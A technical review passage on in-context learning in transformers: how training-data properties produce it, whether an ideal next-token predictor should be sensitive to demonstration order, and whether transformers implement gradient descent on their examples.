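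Models did better on this test when more of the training sequences were "bursty", with the final character already present three times among the eight. They also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Both properties were necessary. Varying the drawings of each character also helped, as did giving each character several possible labels, one of which applied throughout a sequence. Most models that used context well remembered the training labels poorly. The exceptions were models trained on a Zipfian distribution, in which a character's frequency is proportional to one over its rank, much as a word's is. Those models memorised the common characters and relied on context for new ones.

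However, a skewed distribution may have a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) develops a theory in which training distributions with many extreme or rare cases make it easier to select the right task when prompts differ from training, but make generalisation worse, especially when data are scarce.

The entropy argument works best when a character has several possible labels. If four labels are equally likely, memory alone leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, which one earlier appearance in the sequence removes. If the label never changes, a model that has memorised every label gains nothing from context, yet Chan and colleagues still found in-context learning in this case. This is probably because models learn to copy sooner than they memorise 1,600 labels, so the explanation depends on the course of training rather than the minimum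 of the loss.

Results from longer training support this reading. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues repeated the fixed-label experiment with only bursty sequences and ran it for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the original. The model's ability to use context rose and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Training on more characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced the decline in another artificial setting and traced it to the model slowly switching to a procedure that fits the training data better but generalises worse.

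The decline refutes the rule that whatever lowers the loss also improves in-context learning, but these results don't show that large language models will lose the ability. No model can memorise the continuation of every future document, so context remains useful for predicting natural text. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a training set-up in which the ability lasts.

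Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks of matching size on the same sequences, and none beat chance on the test. This need not conflict with the success of the recurrent network that learned the Wonka and Dursley texts, because that network was tested on new samples from its training distribution, whereas Chan and colleagues tested theirs on new characters with reassigned labels. Their recurrent networks were also worse than the transformer at remembering the training labels. The derivation applies to any architecture that reaches the minimum, but it does not guarantee that a given architecture will reach it, or that two architectures with equal training loss will behave alike outside the training distribution.

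### Parallel phrases and word pairs in real text

Ordinary text contains few labelled examples, but it does contain pairs of phrases built on a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some lines later, "infant mortality in 2013". *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* proposes that models learn from these pairs to use context. To find the pairs, Chen and colleagues trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much that improved its prediction of the later one. The phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

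They then replaced the last word of the later phrase with a random token and continued to train GPT-2 models on the damaged text. Accuracy above chance on nine in-context tasks fell by 51% on average, compared with 1.5% when they damaged the same number of tokens at random. When they spared exact repetitions and damaged only looser parallels, the drop was still 38%, so in-context learning depends on more than copying. The models could still learn the tasks when trained on examples in the ordinary way, which suggests they had lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, not the skills the tasks require.

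This is the best evidence that the account applies to natural language, but it has two weaknesses. The models had already learned from intact text, and training on the random tokens taught them that parallels are misleading. The experiment therefore shows that training can remove the ability by making parallels useless, which is slightly different from showing that parallels created it. The effect also shrank as the models got larger, from a drop of about 70% in the smallest to 38% in the largest, which has only about 1.5 billion parameters.

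Some apparent in-context learning may need even less. *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (Wibisono and Wang, 2024) studies a much older kind of language model, which predicts a word from the other words in the sentence and ignores their order. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, such a model can complete a list of countries and capitals, mainly because the last country often appears alongside its own capital in the training text, so the demonstrations contribute little. LLaMA 2's results fit this explanation. Given six countries with their capitals, it named the capital of a seventh 96% of the time when the capital was also the largest city, but only 58% of the time when it was not. The paper does not claim that transformers work by co-occurrence alone.

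Some structured corpora produce only a narrow ability to learn in context, or almost none. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), models trained on text from an artificial grammar were good at recalling paired items but weak on five other in-context tasks. Models trained on the output of randomly sampled programs showed little in-context learning. Models trained on data generated by self-play, which changed as training went on, improved on all six tasks. Next-token prediction alone is clearly not enough, and the range of patterns in the data seems to matter as much as whether it has patterns at all.

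### Low loss without few-shot learning

Wibisono and Wang prove that a model's loss can fall with context, as the derivation requires, without the model learning a task from demonstrations. In one of their cases, every training sentence starts with the first word of a pair, continues with a fixed number of unrelated words and ends with the second word of the pair. A model with the lowest possible loss uses context perfectly, since it recalls the first word when it predicts the last. But suppose the pairs are countries and capitals, with four words between them. Given the prompt "France Paris Japan Tokyo Kenya", the model will answer "Paris", because in training the sixth word was always paired with the first. Transformers with one and five layers failed in the same way, with accuracy of 1% or less.

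Real corpora show a milder version of the gap. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained Korean language models with 1.3 billion parameters on different kinds of text. They measured each model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on the same mixed validation set. The table shows four of the models, each with 70 demonstrations in the prompt. Always choosing the most common label would score 50.4 on sentiment and 8.3 on news topics.

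| Training text | Perplexity | Sentiment, accuracy (%) | News topics, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 83.5 | 60.7 |
| Online communities | 171 | 57.8 | 11.0 |
| Comment threads | 225 | 79.8 | 36.2 |
| Mixed public datasets | 226 | 69.9 | 43.3 |

The model trained on online communities had a loss 0.28 nats per token lower than the one trained on comment threads, yet it was far worse at both tasks. Without any demonstrations, the communities model scored 69.4% on sentiment, so the 70 examples made it worse. These results don't contradict the derivation, because each model had trained on only one part of the mixed validation set and none was near the minimum loss for the whole set. Shin and colleagues also found that perplexity and few-shot accuracy improved together within a single training run. But across different models, a lower loss doesn't reliably show which one learns better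 from examples.

The total loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so large errors in rare contexts barely raise it. Suppose one training text in a million resembles the film-review prompt, with four labels among 1,000 tokens, and a model loses one nat more than necessary on each of those labels. Its average loss rises by only four billionths of a nat per token, which no training run could detect. The model's answers in rare contexts may still improve, since what it learns from common contexts with the same structure can carry over, but that depends on how networks generalise and does not follow from the loss. A model could therefore be extremely close to the minimum and still shift its answer by a nat when someone reorders four reviews.

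## Would an ideal next-token predictor care about order?

Whether order matters to an ideal next-token predictor depends on its training data. A model with the lowest possible loss matches the true probabilities in every context that its training data can produce, as the previous section explained. It therefore has to use the order of the demonstrations if order carries information in those data, and otherwise gives the same answer in any order.

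### When order carries no information

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability is the same in every order. Suppose that each training sequence consists of pairs of inputs and labels. Write $d_1,\dots,d_n$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $y$ for a candidate label. Under the true distribution $Q$, the probability of $y$ is

$$Q(y\mid d_1,\dots,d_n,x)=\frac{Q(d_1,\dots,d_n,(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}Q(d_1,\dots,d_n,(x,y'))}.$$

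If the sequence is exchangeable, reordering the demonstrations doesn't change the numerator or any term in the denominator, so the prediction stays the same. A model whose prediction changes must therefore have a loss above the minimum, unless the training data could never have produced the prompt.

Exchangeable items need not be independent. With the two biased coins of the earlier example, the first toss carries information about the second, yet a record of seven heads and three tails has the same probability in every order. De Finetti's theorem says that every exchangeable sequence that could go on forever behaves as if someone drew a hidden quantity once, such as the bias of a coin, and then drew each item independently given that quantity. An ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule to infer the hidden quantity from the items. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large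 Language Models Bayesian?*, conclude from the theorem that in-context learning on independent draws corresponds to Bayesian inference of this kind if and only if the model's own probabilities are exchangeable.

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on a task in which the order of the demonstrations carries no information. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, each a point labelled with which of two overlapping clouds it came from, and the model had to label one more point. The clouds moved from prompt to prompt, so the model had to infer their locations from the demonstrations. A classifier that knew the true locations would have scored 84.6%. The transformer scored 78.3% with information about the position of each demonstration and 78.2% without it. Without that information, this network gives exactly the same answer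 whatever the order of the demonstrations, so ignoring order barely reduced accuracy on this task.

The 78.0% accuracy reported with shuffled demonstrations adds little evidence about whether the model ignores order. Shuffling independent draws produces another list from the same distribution, so even a highly order-sensitive model would have the same average accuracy. Testing whether a model ignores order requires comparing its predictions for the same demonstrations in different orders.

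Chlon, Khamis and colleagues made that comparison in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025). They trained small transformers on independent coin tosses, then presented the same tosses in 500 orders. Even in networks with position information, the variance of the predictions across orders was at most about one in a million. If this is the variance of a probability, the typical change was at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

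Training on order-free data can thus produce a network that is almost insensitive to order. However, both experiments used networks without a causal mask, unlike the language models in the earlier sections. Chaudhry and Gadkari also combined each input and its label into a single token. When they supplied inputs and labels as alternating tokens, as in an ordinary prompt, accuracy stayed at chance.

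### When recent items are more informative

Ordinary text is not exchangeable, because a topic tends to last for a few sentences and then change. The most recent sentences are therefore often the best guide to the next one.

Suppose a hidden source favours either label A or label B. It produces the favoured label with probability 0.8, and between items the favoured label switches with probability 0.2. An ideal predictor tracks the probability that the source currently favours A. It starts at 0.5, applies Bayes' rule after each label, and then allows for a possible switch. The table shows this calculation for the sequence A A B B.

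| Label | Probability that the source favours A | After a possible switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| A | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.30 |

After A A B B, the next label is A with probability 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38. After B B A A, the probability is 0.62 by symmetry. If the source never switches, both probabilities are 0.5, because only the number of each label matters.

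The two orders differ by 0.97 nats in the margin for A. The same reasoning applies to the film-review prompt, whose labels originally alternate but end with two negatives when reordered. If labels came from this source and each review depended only on its own label, an ideal predictor's margin for "positive" would fall by 0.77 nats after the reordering. This kind of order effect would therefore be correct for a model trained on such data.

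The switching source is stationary, so the entropy derivation in the previous section still applies, and average loss never rises with context. This result follows from stationarity, which is a weaker condition on the data than exchangeability. Minimising loss can therefore produce in-context learning in a model without making its predictions independent of order.

Neither a switching source nor a fixed recency bias explains by itself why order matters less on classification tasks as demonstrations accumulate. An ideal predictor could still show this decline if it were unsure whether order mattered, because labels don't cluster in a long shuffled list, which is evidence that the order is arbitrary.

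### Hidden concepts and unnatural prompts

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives a fuller account of how training on ordered text could lead to in-context learning. In its model of pretraining, each document has a hidden concept. One concept might be the short biography, which typically moves from name to nationality to occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and produces a token in each. The switching source is a hidden Markov model with two states.

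A prompt joins several independent examples of one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The ideal prediction averages over the possible concepts $\theta$, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_\theta p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,p(\theta\mid\text{prompt}).$$

As examples accumulate, the weight on the right concept approaches one, and the predictor behaves as though it had learned the task. But prompts are unlike natural text. A biography seldom goes directly from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples can be misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictor eventually favours the right concept if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet.

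The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many examples, so it does not predict how the order of four examples matters. With so few, even an ideal predictor may respond to order, because the hidden state at the end of one example affects the model's predictions for the next. Falck and colleagues note that the likelihood in this account is not exchangeable, although the further assumptions make it behave much as if it were.

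To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained networks on it with next-token loss alone. Transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. A transformer trained on text with a single concept, or with random transitions, did not learn in context. The researchers then drew ten sets of four examples and arranged each set in all 24 orders. A four-layer transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set.

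Next-token training on a simple artificial language can therefore produce large order effects, but an ideal predictor might not show them. The four-layer transformer had not minimised its loss, which was 1.50 on held-out text compared with 1.33 for a 12-layer one. The larger model was also more accurate with 64 examples in the prompt, at 81% against 60%. Since the five concepts are fully specified, one can calculate the ideal prediction for each of the 24 orders. Any part of the spread across orders that the ideal predictor did not share would be the transformer's error.

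The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports criticisms of this account by Ferenc Huszár and Gabriel Poesia. Huszár objects that it makes very strong assumptions about how the task in the prompt relates to the training mixture, and that the task is closer to completing a sequence than to classification. Poesia points out that even if a Bayesian predictor achieves the best possible accuracy, another model might match that accuracy and behave differently.

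Poesia's objection is somewhat weaker when the measure is log loss, because the minimum then determines the probabilities as well as the most likely answer. But prompts in this account are improbable sequences, and errors in rare contexts barely raise the loss, as the previous section showed. Huszár's objection is harder to answer, because the theorem assumes that the prompt's concept is among the training concepts, and in-context learning failed when Xie and colleagues tried five new concepts.

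A later analysis, which Zhou and colleagues summarise, drops the restrictive assumptions. It bounds the in-context error at $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components in the training mixture and $\tau$ is the length of the context. With five components and 50 tokens, the bound is about 0.03 nats. This bound helps explain why context is useful, but a limit on the error doesn't show which order will do better.

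### Testing language models on coin tosses

Falck and colleagues tested whether real language models are exchangeable predictors by checking for the martingale property. Under this property, an outcome has the same probability at the next position as at any later one, given the items so far. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next toss and then generates 50 tosses itself. Averaged over many continuations, heads should still come up 60% of the time on the 50th toss, because the model's own output contains no new information about the coin. Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so a model that lacks it is not exchangeable.

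The models included Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Each prompt stated that the tosses were independent and identically distributed, then listed 20 to 100 of them. The experimenters generated 200 continuations per setting and compared the share of heads in the first and second halves. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor when the continuations were half as long as the observed data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the continuations were twice as long as the data.

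The models did worse on numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. All but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5's generated numbers had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian predictor's variance can't fall below 1 on this task. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Part of the failure over long continuations may come from small errors accumulating. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction on 1% of steps, about 63% of 100-step continuations contain at least one departure. Falck and colleagues anticipated this and concentrated on shorter continuations. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models broadly follow Bayesian updating on coin tosses, and they attribute most deviations to poor starting assumptions about the coin. This is compatible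 with the failure over long continuations, because a model can update sensibly from toss to toss and still drift when it generates a long series.

The martingale test does not measure sensitivity to the order of the demonstrations, because Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed tosses before generating each continuation, which averaged out any effect of order.

A model can also fail the test and still be an ideal predictor of its training data. For the switching source, the ideal probability of A after A A B B is 0.38 for the next label but 0.48 for the fifth label ahead, since the source may have switched by then. So the failures are strong evidence against exchangeable prediction, but they don't show that the models predict their training text badly. The training data seem to matter. When Falck and colleagues trained a small GPT-3 model further on 10,000 sequences of tosses, it came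 closer to the martingale property, though it still failed some checks.

### What order sensitivity costs in loss

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exchangeable, and argue that the important question is how much loss this costs. For a given set of demonstrations, let $b$ be the ideal Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when they appear in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all orders. Then

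$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the true probabilities are $b$, and $J$ is the extra loss from relying on a single order instead of averaging over orders. A model is "Bayesian in expectation" if its averaged prediction is close to the ideal, even though its predictions for single orders are not.

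Suppose that order is irrelevant and the ideal probability of A is 0.5, but the model gives 0.38 in one order and 0.62 in the other. The average is right, so the excess loss is just $J$, or 0.03 nats, even though changing the order moves the margin by almost a nat and reverses the answer. This supports the claim that an order-sensitive model can be a good predictor overall. It also shows that training puts little pressure on the model to remove the effect, even in contexts that occur often.

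Chlon and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models predict the next toss of a coin after 256 tosses. After mixing in a 1% share of even odds to rule out probabilities near zero, they measured an extra loss of 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. Few-shot prompts are much shorter. With only four examples of a four-way choice, even the order-averaged prediction of the 7B model differed from the ideal by 0.12 bits.

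Using a single order instead of averaging over several raises the loss by widely varying amounts. On MMLU exam questions, averaging the 7B model's predictions over 16 orders lowered the loss by 0.0023 nats, with no reliable change in accuracy. When the model answered questions from a set of evidence passages, averaging over the order of the passages lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token. The reduction for Llama 3.1-8B on the same task was about a tenth as large.

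One of their experiments reset the position numbers at the start of every demonstration, which removed the usual signal of which came first. On a task where the first demonstration had special relevance, the loss of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. On a task where order was irrelevant, the same change reduced the variance across orders by a factor of 21, though it raised the loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats, perhaps because such position numbers never appeared in training. Position information is thus necessary for some tasks and causes arbitrary variation in others, as one would expect if the model learned to use order because order often matters in its training text.

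However, the reply does not fully explain order sensitivity. One can calculate $J$ only after observing how the model responds to different orders. A low overall loss only loosely limits the typical size of the effect, and it does not determine which label will gain.

### Making the claim testable

A defender of the training-objective account can explain any observed order effect by pointing out that text has order. This is plausible, but it would fit any result. The table shows the ideal predictions for the switching source at different switching probabilities. The last column is the margin for A after B B A A minus the margin for A after A A B B, so a positive number means recency bias.

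| Switching probability | P(A) after A A B B | P(A) after B B A A | Difference in margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.34 |

At a switching probability of 0.8, the source tends to alternate, and the ideal predictor leans towards the label that came earlier. Anyone free to choose the switching probability after seeing the results can explain recency bias, its opposite or no effect at all. Telling the model that the items are independent, as Falck and colleagues did, doesn't remove this freedom, because people made up some of the lists of supposedly random tosses in ordinary text, and an ideal predictor of text would have to allow for those too.

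For a given prompt, the ideal prediction depends only on the training data, so two models trained on the same data cannot both be ideal if they respond differently to the same reordering. Lu and colleagues found that a good order for one model was often a poor one for another. Where such models share their training data, we can conclude, without measuring the text, that its order does not fully explain their sensitivity to order.

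Going further would require measuring the training text without using a language model. Researchers could collect passages that resemble few-shot prompts, such as lists of reviews with ratings, and count how often labels a given distance apart match. In exchangeable data the match rate is the same at every distance, and for the source that never switches it is 68%. With a switching probability of 0.2, the rate falls from 61% for neighbouring labels to 56% for labels two places apart and 54% for those three apart.

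Researchers could use these rates to estimate how strongly the source favours a label and how often it switches labels. They could then predict, before testing the model, by how many nats each reordering should move the margin. They would also have to choose the passages in advance, because a large corpus probably contains some kind of list to match almost any result. If the match rate for review lists were flat and the model still shifted its answer by a nat, the order of such lists would not explain the shift.

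An experiment could then test the cause by shuffling the items in these lists throughout the training text and training a second model on the result. If the order of text is responsible, the second model should show a smaller order effect on prompts that resemble the lists. If its recency bias were just as strong, something else would have to be the cause, such as the network's architecture.

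## Does the model run gradient descent on its examples?

The in-context gradient descent account is more specific about the effect of demonstration order than the training-objective account, because it describes the procedure that the forward pass follows. Gradient descent gives the same answer in any order if each step uses the average loss over all the demonstrations, but usually not if each step uses a single demonstration. Whether the account can explain order effects therefore depends on which of these a transformer could carry out, and on whether language models do anything similar.

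### One gradient step in one attention layer

The construction of von Oswald and colleagues uses a linear attention layer, which multiplies each vector by its matching score directly and skips the step that turns scores into proportions. Each demonstration is a single vector that holds an input and its label, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the query is $(x_q, 0)$, with an empty slot for the label. The loss on $N$ demonstrations is

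$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i-y_i)^2.$$

Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 2), the query is 3, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2. The slope of the loss at the start is −(2×1 + 2×2)/2 = −3. One gradient step moves the weight to 0.6, so the prediction is 1.8.

The attention layer gets the same answer without a separate weight $w$. Von Oswald and colleagues choose its matrices so that the score between the query and a demonstration is the product of their inputs, which gives 3 and 6 here. The layer multiplies each score by the demonstration's error at the starting weight, $0 - 2 = -2$ in both cases, and adds the results to get −18. It then scales the sum by the step size divided by $N$, or 0.1, and writes −1.8 into the query's empty slot. A final change of sign gives 1.8. For a starting weight of zero, the general formula is

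$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,x_i\,x_q,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies this formula with linear kernel regression, in which each label counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query.

A sum is the same in any order, so the layer predicts 1.8 whichever demonstration comes first. A causal mask makes no difference in a single layer, because the query comes last and can attend to every demonstration.

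### One example at a time

The alternative is to take a full step on each demonstration in turn:

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,(y_i-w x_i)\,x_i.$$

| Order | Weight after first | Weight after second | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), then (2, 2) | 0.40 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| (2, 2), then (1, 2) | 0.80 | 1.04 | 3.12 |

Both predictions exceed 1.8 because each demonstration now gets the full step of 0.2 instead of half. They differ by 0.48 solely because of the order. A weight of 2 fits the demonstration (1, 2) exactly and gives an answer of 6, while a weight of 1 fits (2, 2) and gives an answer of 3. In each order, the prediction leans towards the answer that fits the last demonstration.

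This holds for any two demonstrations and a single weight. The prediction with demonstration 2 last, minus the prediction with demonstration 1 last, is

$$\eta^2 x_1^2 x_2^2\left(\frac{y_2}{x_2}-\frac{y_1}{x_1}\right)x_q,$$

and $y_i/x_i$ is the weight that fits demonstration $i$ exactly. The last demonstration therefore always gains. The starting weight does not appear in the formula, and the gap disappears if the same weight fits both demonstrations. Because the gap grows with the square of the step size, a step of 0.02 instead of 0.2 would shrink it from 0.48 to about 0.005.

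When inputs have several components, the gap also depends on how similar the two inputs are. If their similarity is zero, there is no gap, and if it is negative, the gap can favour the earlier label instead. So two models that represent the same reviews differently could respond differently to the same reordering.

### What trained networks learn to do

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers on regression problems, and the trained layers matched the researchers' construction in both predictions and weights. When the researchers applied a trained layer repeatedly, with damped updates, its loss fell just as it does under repeated gradient steps. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains why a single trained layer matches the construction: for this kind of layer and problem, the training loss is lowest exactly when the layer performs one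 gradient step.

Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent in the same experiments, and their behaviour was better described by a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. In ordinary prompts, inputs and labels are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on data in this format, it matched one gradient step instead of two. They think the first layer copied each label next to its input, leaving only the second layer to carry out a gradient step.

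Working in parallel on a different construction, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a fixed number of transformer layers can take a gradient step on one demonstration and apply the new weight to the query. Stacking such groups of layers gives gradient descent on one demonstration at a time, so the result depends on the order of the demonstrations. They also proved that a transformer can compute the exact solution to a regression problem by adding one demonstration at a time.

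They then trained transformers with a causal mask on regression problems with eight input components and up to 40 demonstrations, and compared the predictions with those of several textbook methods. The best network, which had 16 layers, closely matched ordinary least squares, which finds the weights with the lowest squared error on the demonstrations. The squared difference between their predictions was below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. Gradient descent matched the network clearly less well, whether it made one pass through the demonstrations one at a time or took a single step on all of them together.

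One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and networks with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares.

Least squares and ridge regression make the same predictions whatever order the examples come in. The 16-layer network stayed close to such a method, so on average its predictions could not have varied much with order. The earlier experiments on order-free data used networks without a causal mask, but this result shows that a trained network can almost ignore order even with one.

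Akyürek and colleagues also trained small auxiliary networks to recover particular quantities from their networks' internal vectors. The sum of inputs times labels became recoverable around layer 7, and the fitted weights around layer 12. This suggests that the network fits a model to the demonstrations. But gradient descent and the exact solution both use that sum, so finding it doesn't show which method the network follows.

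### The claim about full language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a pretrained language model produces "meta-gradients" from the demonstrations and applies them to itself through attention, so that in-context learning amounts to implicit fine-tuning.

The argument starts from an identity. Gradient descent on a linear layer with weights $W_0$ adds a term $e_i x_i^\top$ for each training input $x_i$, where $e_i$ is the error signal multiplied by the step size. The output for a new input $x$ is then

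$$(W_0+\Delta W)x=W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The last term has the form of linear attention, with the inputs $x_i$ as keys and the error signals $e_i$ as values. Dai and colleagues use the identity in the opposite direction, treating the part of the attention output that comes from the demonstrations as the effect of a weight change $\Delta W$.

The reverse reading has two gaps. Ordinary attention converts its scores into proportions, so the identity holds only approximately. The algebra also works with any vectors in place of the error signals, even vectors that are not the errors of any loss. The identity therefore gives no reason to think that the change improves the model's answers, so the claim depends on experiments that compare in-context learning with fine-tuning on real tasks.

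Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined those experiments in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the same language models with 1.3 billion parameters. One measure compares how demonstrations change the output of each attention layer with how fine-tuning changes it. The score is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the outputs to equal length before subtracting them to calculate the changes, and Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can then score 0.25. Without the rescaling, the average score over six tasks was 0.10, which corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees between the changes.

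Untrained networks scored at least as high as the trained model on this measure in four of the five tasks compared. An untrained network cannot learn in context, so a score of this size is not evidence of learned gradient descent. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, was more favourable to the hypothesis. The trained model scored higher on three of the five tasks and the same or lower on the other two.

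Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural mismatch. Fine-tuning adjusts early layers using information from later ones, but in a forward pass information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own intermediate prediction and takes a step after every token, so its result can depend on order. It raised the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still an angle of about 80 degrees. Fine-tuning the whole model is a poor description of what happens in the forward pass, though some looser correspondence may exist.

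### The argument from order

Dai and colleagues' claim requires pretraining itself to produce weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent for any well-defined task. The constructions of von Oswald and Akyürek show only that such weights exist for particular tasks. Shen and colleagues treat the existence of such weights as a separate hypothesis, and their main argument against the equivalence concerns the order of the examples.

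An algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, on their definition, if training the model on the demonstrations and then giving it the query alone always yields the same output as giving it the demonstrations and query in a prompt. Let $M(\sigma, x)$ be the output for query $x$ when the prompt contains the demonstrations in order $\sigma$, and let $M_\sigma(x)$ be the output for the query alone after the algorithm has trained the model on them in that order. Equivalence means that the two are equal for every order, so for any orders $\sigma$ and $\tau$,

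$$M(\sigma,x)-M(\tau,x)=M_\sigma(x)-M_\tau(x).$$

Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. In-context learning in language models does depend on the order, so the two are not equivalent.

This argument is valid, and it also applies if the gradient descent takes place in a small model anywhere inside the large one, as long as it averages over the demonstrations and nothing else in the network makes the output depend on their order. But it refutes only exact equivalence, because a model might take an averaged gradient step in one layer and acquire a recency bias in another.

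The theorem does not immediately rule out algorithms that are themselves sensitive to order, so one has to compare how much order affects them with how much it affects in-context learning. The LLaMA-7B test described earlier was designed to do this. Shen and colleagues calculated how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied across the orders, then combined the results. The order-sensitive variants they tested were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates on small batches, and Adam, which adapts its step sizes. In-context learning also varied more than either of them with Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

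The comparison with SGD and Adam is weaker than the theorem, for several reasons.

- **Fine-tuning settings.** Training went through the demonstrations 200 times, and Shen and colleagues measured sensitivity every 20 passes. A forward pass reads the demonstrations once. Since sensitivity fell as training continued, the measurements leave open what a single pass with a large step would do. The learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0005, and order effects shrink rapidly as steps get smaller.
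- **An unidentified hidden model.** To imitate gradient descent in a hidden model, they trained one set of attention weights in a single middle or late layer. They chose these weights on the basis of the earlier constructions, and acknowledge that a search over all possible parts of the network was not feasible. A hidden model elsewhere, with its own loss and step size, could have a different order sensitivity.
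- **Older models and one task.** All three models date from 2023 or earlier and have six or seven billion parameters, and the order test used only news classification.
- **A measure without a direction.** The combined variation covers the whole vocabulary and does not show which label gained.

Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed weights don't resemble those of real models. At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the von Oswald construction's matrices would be zero, while the real matrices are much denser. But a network can carry out the same computation with dense matrices if it represents inputs and labels in rotated coordinates, which weakens the objection. A better objection is that the construction divides by the number of demonstrations without explaining how the network would obtain that number.

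### How a causal mask produces sequential updates

The strongest reply to the order argument accepts that averaged gradient descent is wrong and derives a sequential version from the causal mask. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, stack several copies of von Oswald and colleagues' layer. If all demonstrations can attend to one another, each layer performs one more step of averaged gradient descent. With a causal mask, each position $j$ in the prompt has its own weight, which changes from one layer to the next according to

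$$w_j^{(l)}=w_j^{(l-1)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\le j}\left(y_i-w_i^{(l-1)}x_i\right)x_i,$$

where $l$ counts the layers and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The first demonstration can only learn from itself. Later positions then build on the errors that earlier positions made with less information. The table applies the formula to the two demonstrations above, with the same step size of 0.2.

| Layers | No mask, either order | Mask, (2, 2) last | Mask, (1, 2) last |
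|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 3.79 | 4.51 |
| Limit | 3.60 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

The order of the demonstrations has no effect in a model with one layer, a slight effect with two, and an extreme effect in the limit of many layers. Ding and colleagues prove that in this limit the weights follow online gradient descent, which takes one step per demonstration, just large enough to fit that demonstration exactly. With a single weight, each step erases everything learned before, so only the last demonstration counts, but with more input components, earlier demonstrations keep some influence.

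The step size in the limit never decreases, so the predictions may not converge to the least-squares answer even with unlimited demonstrations. In a simulation with 16 input components and noiseless labels, the infinitely deep causal version needed more than 100 demonstrations to bring its squared error below 0.01.

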